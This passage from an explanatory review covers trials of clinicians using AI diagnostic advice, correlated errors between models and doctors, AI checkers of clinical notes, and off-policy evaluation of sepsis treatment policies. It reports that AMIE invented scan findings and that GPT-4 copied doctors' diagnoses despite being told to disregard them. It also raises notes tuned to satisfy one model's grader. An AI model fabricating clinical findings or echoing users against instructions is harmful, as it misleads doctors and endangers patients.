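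The cardiology trial by O'Sullivan and colleagues is the best evidence here that review can work well. It used the records of 107 real patients, most of whom had come to a Stanford clinic with a suspected inherited heart muscle disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without. Both could see the original scans and heart tracings, but AMIE was given only the written reports. The cardiologist with AMIE could read its assessment and question it in a chat. Subspecialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which one had been made with AMIE.

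The subspecialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively. Overall, they preferred the AMIE-assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%, and called the rest a tie.

The cardiologists reported that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained a clinically significant hallucination, or made-up information. In one case it described abnormal ridges in the heart muscle that were not in the scan report, then withdrew the claim when a cardiologist asked about it. In other cases it assumed the patient's sex or confused measurements taken during exercise with those taken at rest.

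O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists catch most hallucinations. Their data don't quite establish this, because the 6.5% includes only hallucinations the cardiologists noticed and reported. The lower overall error rate of the assisted assessments is stronger evidence. The subspecialists judged the finished assessments, so a hallucination the cardiologist missed could still count against AMIE.

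But this trial was also done on paper. Nobody took a history or examined a patient, so neither the cardiologists nor the people marking their work could learn any fact about a patient that the records left out. The subspecialists seem to have liked the assisted assessments partly because they were more comprehensive, and the academics in Kano may have liked the same thing.

### Why the results differ

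Expertise is probably part of the reason. The cardiologists were working in their own specialty, although on a rare group of diseases, and experience also helped in the mammography experiment. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even more encouraging result. When 153 primary care doctors were shown photographs of skin conditions, wrong AI suggestions had almost no effect on their accuracy. In an interview for Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explained that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

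The skin study is weaker support for this than it looks. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy by much. Medical students seemed to defer to the AI more often than the doctors did, but the study counted people as deferential if they were wrong on every case where the AI was wrong. That would include a student who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer.

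Time may also matter, although none of these trials varied it. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, including time to write up their reasoning. The cardiologists worked from stored records with no patient waiting. An intensive care doctor who gets a new recommendation for every patient every four hours has less time to go back to the original scans.

How easily a doctor can see the error seems at least as important. The cardiologist could open the report and see that the ridges AMIE invented weren't in it. But a doctor has to redo much of a suggested diagnosis to discover that it is wrong. Sánchez suggests that AI has done well in breast screening because the software marks a spot on an image and the radiologist can look at it. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0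 without AI, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez presents his explanation as a hypothesis, but it agrees with research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that found people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

These results are discouraging for AI-designed treatments. Almost all of the experiments test diagnosis, where researchers know the right answer and can plant a wrong one. They couldn't do the same with two reasonable doses of vasopressor, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well doctors catch plausible but inferior choices, which are the main worry with an opaque system. Reviewers would presumably do worse on those than on planted errors.

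### Judging the case before seeing the advice

One popular remedy is to have doctors commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning people to decide first or to see the AI's judgement first. Among doctors who received explanations written by a language model, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's judgement first. The researchers recommend that doctors decide first, to preserve independent reasoning. Yet once everyone had seen the same information, the two groups of doctors were about equally accurate.

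*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence in the other direction. Seventy American doctors worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs and commented on the differences. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's view, and 85% when they saw the AI's view first. The gap between the last two scores could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, the group that saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher.

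One reason may be that the doctors influenced the model. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat. In a sample of these cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the doctor's answer. When the model answered first, its list included all three in 3% of cases. A hospital could avoid this influence by giving the model the case without the doctor's opinion and showing the two answers side by side afterwards.

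The two trials also tested different situations. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored higher than the doctors, so anything that made doctors listen to it was likely to raise their scores. Answering before seeing the AI's advice is most useful when the advice is wrong, and may do some harm when it is right. Even in the Everett trial, seeing the AI's opinion lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 8% of the cases where the doctor had answered first. The health workers in Kano had also written a complete plan before they saw any comments, and they still followed bad suggestions nearly as often as good ones.

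Another approach is to warn the doctor when specific advice looks doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warning may have made them think harder, or they may have just trusted the light. The rating was the average verdict of three other language models, so a mistake that all three shared with ChatGPT could have received a green light.

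## Second-opinion models and shared errors

A *second-opinion model* can review every treatment plan at any hour and costs very little. Its value depends on how often it is right when the maker of the plan is wrong. When both get a case wrong, which is called a *shared error*, the second opinion may only make people more confident in a bad plan.

### What the checker has to go on

A second-opinion model can check a clinician's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, AI Consult, at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. It runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A language model receives the record so far, including the clinician's conclusions, and a summary of local guidelines. It returns green for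 no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back.

A second model can check a treatment plan made by a first model. The second model needs the patient's record and the plan, and the hospital has to decide whether to include the first model's written reasons. Those reasons may expose a mistake, but they may also steer the second model towards the same mistake. If the plan comes from a model trained on thousands of intensive care records, a language model can compare it with guidelines and general medical knowledge, but it can't look up the pattern in those records that led to the recommended dose.

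When several models vote, each one receives the patient's record without the others' answers, and a program counts or weighs the results. The program must be able to tell which answers match, which is easy when every model picks from the same 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and much harder when each writes a plan in its own words.

In all of these arrangements, the checker usually works from the same patient record as the maker of the plan. If nobody wrote down an allergy, adding more models won't reveal it.

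### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a clinician gets 10 cases in 100 wrong, and the hospital can choose between two checkers that also get 10 wrong. The first fails on the same cases as the clinician and will catch none of the errors, while the second fails on 10 different cases, so it could catch all of them but would also raise 10 false alarms. Even a model that gets 20 cases wrong would be a better checker than the first, as long as the clinician got few of those 20 wrong.

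*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that each hospital measure this overlap before adopting a model. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both answers against a standard chosen in advance. The paper illustrates the audit with 1,000 hypothetical cases, in which only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%.

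| Cases | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| **Total** | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases overall and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about 7 in 1,000. In the audit, both were wrong in 15 per 1,000, or 2.1 times as many.

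The model is still useful here. It is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong (84%), compared with an expected 88 if their errors were independent. The overlap reduces the value of agreement more, because a hospital that stops checking whenever the clinician and model agree could let through about twice as many errors as it would expect if the errors were independent.

Some shared errors would still attract attention, because the clinician and the model may be wrong in different ways. If one proposes the wrong antibiotic and the other proposes none when the patient needs one, they visibly disagree. Recording whether the two wrong answers match would therefore help. When the two disagree, Amoei and colleagues recommend asking an independent second clinician. Always siding with the model would be a mistake in this example, since the clinician is right in 60 of the 140 cases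 where exactly one of them is wrong.

The audit needs many cases. With 15 shared errors in 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.9% to 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors are more than, for example, 1.2 times as common as they would be if the model's errors were independent of the clinician's. Here that threshold is about 0.86%, and the whole interval is above it, so this model fails. But a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of this size. It would share about seven errors with the clinician on average, and the interval would be entirely below the threshold only if the model shared two or fewer. With 20,000 cases, it would pass 60% of the time. If the interval includes the threshold, Amoei and colleagues would have the hospital review more cases or restrict where it uses the model.

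Someone also has to decide which answers were right, which is feasible for an overdose or a missed diagnosis but not for a choice between two reasonable doses of vasopressor. Amoei and colleagues know of no published table like the one above for a hospital's own cases.

If both parties were models, the plan-making model would take the clinician's place in the table. Running two models on 20,000 old cases would cost little, but experts would still have to judge the answers. The hospital would also need to run each model several times per case, because the same input can produce different answers, and repeat the audit whenever either supplier updated its model. The bottom right cell, which counts the cases both models get wrong, would matter most. With the same error rates, it could contain as many as 75 cases, if the checker failed only where the maker did. The checker would then be right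 in only 20 of the 95 cases the maker got wrong, although its overall accuracy would still be 92.5%.

### How often errors coincide

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. One way to make a program more dependable is to have several teams write it independently and run the versions side by side. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs each. As Amoei and colleagues recount, the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

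Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why we should expect this if some inputs are harder than others. In an invented example, half of all cases are easy, and each of two readers gets 1% of them wrong. The other half are hard, and each reader gets 19% of those wrong. Each reader's overall error rate is 10%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases. The actual figure is the average of 0.01% and 3.61%, or about 1.8%, even though neither reader influenced the other. Hard cases alone could therefore produce an overlap like the one in the audit example, and using a checker from a different company wouldn't remove it.

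Language models also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on general subjects. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349 open models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

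Errors overlapped more between models that came from the same company or shared an architecture, so it makes some sense to buy the checker from a different supplier. But errors also overlapped more between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Wrong answer keys could explain part of this, because two good models would both lose a mark for the same correct answer. Kim and colleagues didn't separate such cases from real mistakes, but these cases seem unlikely to account for most of the overlap.

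Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers to grade the others. This gave weaker models too much credit, because wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the grading model's own. Models from the same company as the grading model often benefited most. Models stronger than the grading model got too little credit. A hospital that used an older, cheaper model to check a newer one should expect many false alarms.

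Shared errors can also make a majority vote wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered questions about a subject far from medicine. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes couldn't identify which model that was. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

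Voting has worked better for medical diagnosis. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave 2,133 written cases to five language models, all now several generations old, and compared the models' answers with about 40,000 from physicians. Each model listed five possible diagnoses per case. A combined list from all five models contained the right diagnosis more often than any single model's list, but its top-ranked diagnosis was right only about as often as the best model's.

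Two differences may explain why the vote did better here than in the legal test. Zöller and colleagues gave more weight to models that had done well on other cases, which a simple majority vote doesn't do. The models also wrote their diagnoses in free text, so they had many more ways to be wrong and were less likely to agree on the same wrong answer. A choice among 12 or 25 dose combinations is closer to the legal test in this respect.

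Physicians complemented the models better than other models did. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician had named it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians missed the diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models had it in 31% to 51% of those. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they gave the same first choice less often than two models that were both wrong. Adding one physician's answer improved every model's results, although most models were more accurate than the average physician.

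This is good evidence for pairing a model with a person instead of with a second model, but it has limits. The cases came from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis, and its editors may have favoured interesting ones. Nobody had to choose a treatment. Newer models will miss fewer diagnoses, and those they still miss may be the ones doctors also find hardest. Amoei and colleagues note that in breast screening, tumours that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

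The physicians and models in that study never saw each other's answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 was far more likely to include the doctor's diagnoses when it answered second. It also included all of the doctor's recommended next steps in 52% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 24% when it answered first. Everett and colleagues made this comparison after the trial, on only 58 cases, and a repeated diagnosis may be correct. But if a model tends to adopt whatever it is shown, an audit in which the two parties answer separately will overstate how independent they are in daily use. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model.

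### Telling a wrong note from a right one

A useful checker must also avoid flagging correct plans. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested this with pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence. One note contained an error, such as the wrong bacterium, and the other was correct. The models read each note separately and decided whether it contained an error. They got credit for a pair only if they flagged the note with the error and cleared the correct one.

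Someone flipping a coin for each note would get 25% of the pairs right. Of the 15 models, 13 did worse than that, averaged over four sets of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese, and the best got 28%.

Most of the models reported errors too readily, which can push a score below 25% even if a model doesn't systematically prefer the wrong note. For example, a model that flagged 80% of notes at random would get 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the pairs right. Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google, flagged 94% of the notes with errors and 93% of the notes without them.

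Researchers often score such models by F1, which can hide this. F1 combines the share of errors that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If half of the notes contain errors, a model that flags every note finds all of them, and half of its alarms are correct. Its F1 is 0.67, which looks respectable, but it gets no pairs right. On the largest English set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest scores on pairs.

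Zhang and Beheshti looked at pairs in which a model had flagged both the faulty note and its corrected version. On the same English set, the evidence that models quoted from the faulty note overlapped with the actual error 69% of the time on average, compared with 13% for a sentence picked at random. A doctor who saw the quotation might reasonably conclude that the model had understood the problem, even though it had also flagged the corrected note.

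All 15 were open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and Zhang and Beheshti gave them no worked examples. The results matter in practice because hospitals can run models like these on their own computers and keep patient data in the building. But the results are a poor guide to the strongest systems. Zhang and Beheshti also tested GPT-5 mini, a smaller commercial model from 2025, on the English set mentioned above, and it got 42.3% of the pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best open model.

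Larger commercial models have been tested on single notes. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, found that GPT-5 correctly judged whether a note contained an error 66.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 had similar scores, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.7%. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 78.5% after a program repeatedly rewrote the instructions, using more than 2,000 training notes to find what worked. Two doctors scored 79.6% and 71.6%. On the part of the test made from real hospital notes, GPT-5 reached 72.9%, still below both doctors, who scored about 76% and 77%.

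Stronger models have replaced all of these and probably do better. A hospital should still test its own checker on pairs, since accuracy on single notes doesn't show whether the checker tends to raise alarms. That tendency matters more in a hospital than in a test where half of the notes are wrong. If 2% of a hospital's plans are bad, a checker that catches 90% of bad plans and wrongly flags 10% of good ones would correctly flag 18 out of 1,000 plans and wrongly flag 98. Clinicians might soon stop reading the warnings.

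### AI Consult in working clinics

Researchers have tested Penda's tool in two large studies. In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Independent physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. In the main part of the study, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Treatment errors occurred in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it.

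The physicians still found treatment errors in 33.6% of the visits where the tool's last signal about treatment was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. Some of these "errors" may only reflect differences of opinion, because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained a treatment error. But staff reports of safety problems include some clear shared errors. One patient received a drug that was unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and another had a positive test for a stomach infection that the clinician missed. The tool didn't suggest anything safer in either case. Other reports describe visits where the tool gave a suitable warning that the clinician didn't see or follow, and visits where the record lacked the necessary facts.

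Korom and colleagues also used two other OpenAI models to grade the notes. GPT-4.1's grades showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors in the AI group and o3's showed 19.1% fewer, compared with 12.7% fewer in the physicians' grades. A clinician who edits a note until one OpenAI model no longer flags errors may produce a note that other OpenAI models rate highly, whether or not the patient is better off. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may have changed in ways that earn better grades from a language model. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

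About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. This gap could be due to chance, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a trial to measure patients' outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers have three-year diplomas and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The model cost about four US cents per patient. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. A panel of family physicians judged these events without knowing which patients'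 clinicians had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The unadjusted odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly unfavourable to AI Consult. Adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers changed it to 0.77, which favours AI Consult. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio was 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit or a harm.

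The two figures can point in opposite directions because the two groups were unevenly distributed across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics that supplied most of the AI patients, the AI group will look worse in the raw totals even if the tool helps at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

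| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| **Both clinics** | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool prevents a fifth of the failures in each clinic, but the total is higher with AI because most of the AI patients attended the clinic that had sicker patients. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients within the same clinic. It also allows for differences between clinical officers, so a few busy officers with many failures have less influence than in the raw totals. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal or give the failure rate at each clinic, so an uneven spread of patients is a likely but unconfirmed explanation.

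The experts read the notes from 2,000 of the visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). But the trial detected no difference in how often patients with a fever got the right antibiotics, or how often officers started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

Better plans might still have helped patients in ways that the trial couldn't detect. About 98% of patients had no treatment failure even without the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Two weeks is also too short to see most benefits of treating blood pressure. But the experts judged the plans from notes that a language model had helped to improve. As in the Nigerian study, such notes may make care look better than it would to someone who had examined the patient.

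The clinical officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's responses that came with a red alert and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision justified only 28.4% of the time.

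At the start of the 2025 study at Penda, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. The rate for clinicians with the tool fell to 20% after Penda made the tool more reliable, began coaching them and showed each one how they compared with colleagues. The coaching and comparisons probably help as long as nearly all the warnings are sound, but they may also make clinicians more likely to follow the few that are unsafe.

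## Testing a treatment policy on past patients' records

Researchers can estimate a treatment policy's average results from old hospital records without putting anyone at risk. These tests are the main evidence for both the AI Clinician and R-LLMC, but they are much harder to do well than tests of a diagnosis.

### Why old records can't mark a treatment

Held-out patient records can't directly score a treatment policy the way they can score a diagnosis. A biopsy result is the same whatever the model answers, but a patient's outcome can depend on which treatment she received. If a policy recommends a vasopressor for a patient who received fluid and survived, her record doesn't show what would have happened if she had received the vasopressor.

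Confounding can distort a comparison between patients whose doctors happened to follow the policy's advice and patients whose doctors didn't. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of severely ill sepsis patients, who may get fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse. A fair comparison has to adjust for the patient's condition at every decision. *Off-policy evaluation* methods attempt this, using records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how a new one would perform.

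### Reweighting past patients

One method gives each past patient a weight, in four steps:

1. Fit a model that estimates how likely clinicians were to give each dose to a patient in a given condition.
2. At each decision, take the probability that the new policy would have given the dose the patient actually received, and divide it by the clinicians' probability.
3. Multiply these ratios over all of the patient's decisions. The product is the patient's *importance weight*.
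4. Average the outcomes, counting each patient in proportion to the weight.

In symbols, *s* is the patient's recorded condition when the dose is chosen, *a* is the dose given, π is the probability that the new policy would give that dose, and μ is the probability that clinicians would give it. *G* is the outcome, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death, and Σ is the sum over all patients.

- importance weight: *w* = [π(*a*₁|*s*₁) ÷ μ(*a*₁|*s*₁)] × [π(*a*₂|*s*₂) ÷ μ(*a*₂|*s*₂)] × …
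- weighted estimate: Σ*wG* ÷ Σ*w*
- effective sample size: (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*²

If the policy always recommends a dose that clinicians give to such patients 20% of the time, a patient who received it has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. She counts for herself and four similar patients who received something else. If the ratio at her next decision is 2, her weight becomes 5 × 2 = 10. A patient who received even one dose that the policy would never give has a weight of zero.

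The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted patients that would give as much information as the weighted records. Suppose four patients have weights of 10, 2, 2 and 0, and only the first two survived. The estimated survival rate is 12 ÷ 14, or 86%, but it would be 14% if the first patient had died. The effective sample size is 14² ÷ (10² + 2² + 2²), or about 1.8.

The weights become more extreme as decisions accumulate. Suppose a policy recommends a single dose each time, and clinicians give that dose at 60% of decisions. Over ten decisions, only 0.6¹⁰ of patients, or about 0.6%, would receive the recommended dose every time. That is about 23 patients in a group of 3,855. If about a fifth of them were expected to die, chance alone could move the estimated death rate by 16 percentage points in either direction. Finding 1,000 matching patients would take about 165,000 records.

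The 60% figure is invented, but the result is realistic. Gottesman and colleagues found an effective sample size of only a few dozen for a sepsis policy tested on 3,855 patients. Three of the AI Clinician's five creators co-wrote the paper.

### Fitting a value model

The main alternative, fitted Q evaluation, works backward from the end of the hospital stay. Researchers first fit a model that predicts the outcome from the patient's condition and the last dose. They then move back one decision and fit a model that predicts the outcome of each dose if the new policy made all the later choices. They repeat this back to the first decision, then average the predictions over the patients who arrived at the hospital.

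The model uses data from every patient, including those who never received what the policy recommends, so the effective sample doesn't shrink to a few patients. But if doctors almost never gave a certain dose to very ill patients, the model extrapolates the dose's effect on them from less ill patients, and the estimate may look as precise as any other.

Doubly robust methods start with the value model's prediction and use the importance weights to correct its errors. With enough data, the answer is right if either the value model or the estimate of clinicians' behaviour is right, but both can be wrong.

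### The AI Clinician and its critics

Every four hours, the AI Clinician assigned each patient to one of 750 groups of patients with similar measurements. For each group, it had learned which of 25 dose combinations was followed by the best chance of surviving for 90 days. The weighted estimate was higher for its treatment choices than for those of clinicians.

In 2019 Jeter and colleagues published a critique questioning whether the AI Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

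In the critique's most damaging finding, a policy of never giving drugs scored higher than clinicians in most of Jeter and colleagues' test runs. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the weighted estimate for such a policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician couldn't be benefiting in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor on average than clinicians give.

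This explains the strange score, but it also shows that the method can fail badly. The weights are meant to correct for untreated patients being healthier, by giving more weight to any very ill patient who received no drugs. But hospitals hardly ever leave very ill patients untreated, so the records contain almost no such patients. The same problem could occur, and be harder to notice, wherever the AI Clinician departs from what doctors usually do for the sickest patients.

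Jeter and colleagues also suggested why a program might favour rare treatments for severely ill patients. *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) summarises their argument that the usual treatments for these patients have consistently poor results, while a rare treatment may look good because a few patients who received it happened to survive. A program that picks the treatment with the best estimated outcome will then tend to pick the rare one.

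Komorowski and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing only treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 groups, more than 5% of past patients had received the recommended treatment. Restricting the choices this way excludes the most unusual treatments but still leaves few patients to test the policy on. If clinicians gave the recommended dose 5% of the time at each of three decisions, one patient in 8,000 would have received it all three times.

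Komorowski and colleagues also used their model to simulate 2.5 million stays under clinicians' usual treatment. It predicted that 22.47% of patients would die, and 22.5% actually did. This is good evidence that the model reproduces ordinary care, but nobody can make the same comparison for doses that doctors didn't give. The researchers described the system as a proof of concept, far from ready to direct treatment.

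### Random doses that beat doctors

The no-drug policy was useful by accident, because nobody could believe its result. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, included such controls on purpose. They compared ten policies, some deliberately foolish, on sepsis records, using nine measures, 13 groups of patients and three ways of scoring outcomes. With five repeats of each combination, that came to 17,550 evaluations.

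The table gives results for one scoring method, which subtracts points for abnormal vital signs during the stay and for death. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Weighted estimate | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs for anyone | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Model trained to imitate clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
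| Best reinforcement learning policy | −3.79 | −0.14 |

The clinicians' actual score was −4.39. Random doses scored higher than the clinicians under the weighted estimate, and very close to the best learned policy. Every policy scored higher than the clinicians under the doubly robust estimate, and giving everyone the maximum dose came second. The imitation model should score about the same as the clinicians it copies, but its doubly robust estimate is far from their actual score.

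Luo and colleagues trace part of the problem to the estimated probabilities that clinicians would choose each treatment. The calculation divides by these probabilities, so patients who received unusual treatment get the largest weights. The model of clinicians' behaviour also makes its largest errors when the probabilities are small. A standard correction for over- or underconfident probabilities made the weights even more extreme.

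The learned policies did better under other conditions, and generally beat the foolish ones when only survival counted. So the experiments don't prove that reinforcement learning fails at treating sepsis, but they make it hard to accept a paper that reports that its policy beat clinicians without reporting how random doses scored on the same test.

### How the records divide time

Most of these studies summarise a patient's stay in four-hour blocks. If the average blood pressure for a block includes readings taken after a vasopressor started, the model treats the drug's effect as part of the patient's condition before treatment. *Off by a beat*, by Tang and colleagues, examines how this misalignment affects sepsis policies. Pei and colleagues avoid it in R-LLMC by using measurements up to the decision and doses from the following four hours.

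Averaging can also hide differences that mattered to the doctor. If one patient's blood pressure falls from 80 to 60 and another's rises from 60 to 80, both may average 70, but a doctor would probably treat them differently. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove a general result about merging histories like this. For a single decision, records of any number of patients determine a policy's value only if all the histories merged into one entry would have had the same weight for each treatment.

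Clinicians also make decisions at irregular intervals, rather than every four hours. A simulated trial from 2026, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found that policies trained on fixed time blocks adapt poorly when the intervals vary. A retrospective test can't detect this if the test records use the same blocks. Shorter blocks may help with some of these problems. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) found that blocks of one or two hours gave the best and most stable overall results, although its comparison was also retrospective.

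### A language-model policy tested on 500 patients

Testing R-LLMC, a much newer system than the AI Clinician, runs into the same difficulty. Pei and colleagues scored survival as +1 and death as −1, discounted by 1% for each extra four-hour step. On 500 held-out patients, the doubly robust estimate of the expected score was 0.881 for R-LLMC and 0.667 for clinicians, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.091 to 0.300.

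The effective sample size was 1.9. A single patient carried two-thirds of the total weight, and 47% of the probability ratios were so extreme that the researchers capped them. Unusual doses are one cause. Small differences at each decision also multiply over a stay, so even a simple model trained to imitate clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.5.

With so little information from the weights, the result depends mostly on the value model. Pei and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the value model alone also favoured R-LLMC. But the doubly robust estimate uses the same value model, as they acknowledge, so an error in that model can bias both estimates. Zhao recommends treating agreement between methods as a diagnostic that doesn't justify their shared assumptions. The confidence interval also omits uncertainty about the fitted models.

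Another check is to convert the score into a death rate. In the test group, 15% of patients died, and a stay had about ten decisions. If every patient had survived, the average score would have been about 0.92, so a score of 0.881 would mean that only about 2% died, assuming that stays were equally long. It is implausible that better dosing of two drugs would prevent six out of seven deaths from sepsis, and Pei and colleagues say that their values are not estimates of changes in mortality. Random doses scored −1.498 on the same test, which is below the lowest possible true value of −1.

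### Another hospital's records

A policy may do worse at a different hospital, so researchers often test it on records from elsewhere. Gottesman and colleagues warn that it may also fail at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment change.

Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on records from a single hospital in Boston and tested it on a much larger database from many hospitals. That database contained more than 10,000 different labels for prescriptions of one vasopressor, norepinephrine. Many hospitals hadn't recorded infusion pump rates, and the researchers left out any hospital whose data they doubted. This was sensible, but the hospitals that remained had good records and may not be typical in other ways.

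Pei and colleagues also tested R-LLMC on records from an intensive care unit in Beijing, where 34% of the 571 patients died. The estimated gain over clinicians fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so it could be due to chance. The researchers changed the system for this test. They kept the language model but refitted the value model on local patients, and considered only vasopressors. To prevent extreme weights, they also blended each policy with the local doctors' own behaviour. This made the estimate more trustworthy, but it also made the policy more similar to the practice it was meant to improve.

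Even a clear success at a second hospital wouldn't rule out confounding, since doctors in both places may give more vasopressor to patients who look worse in person than in their records.

### The stroke registry study

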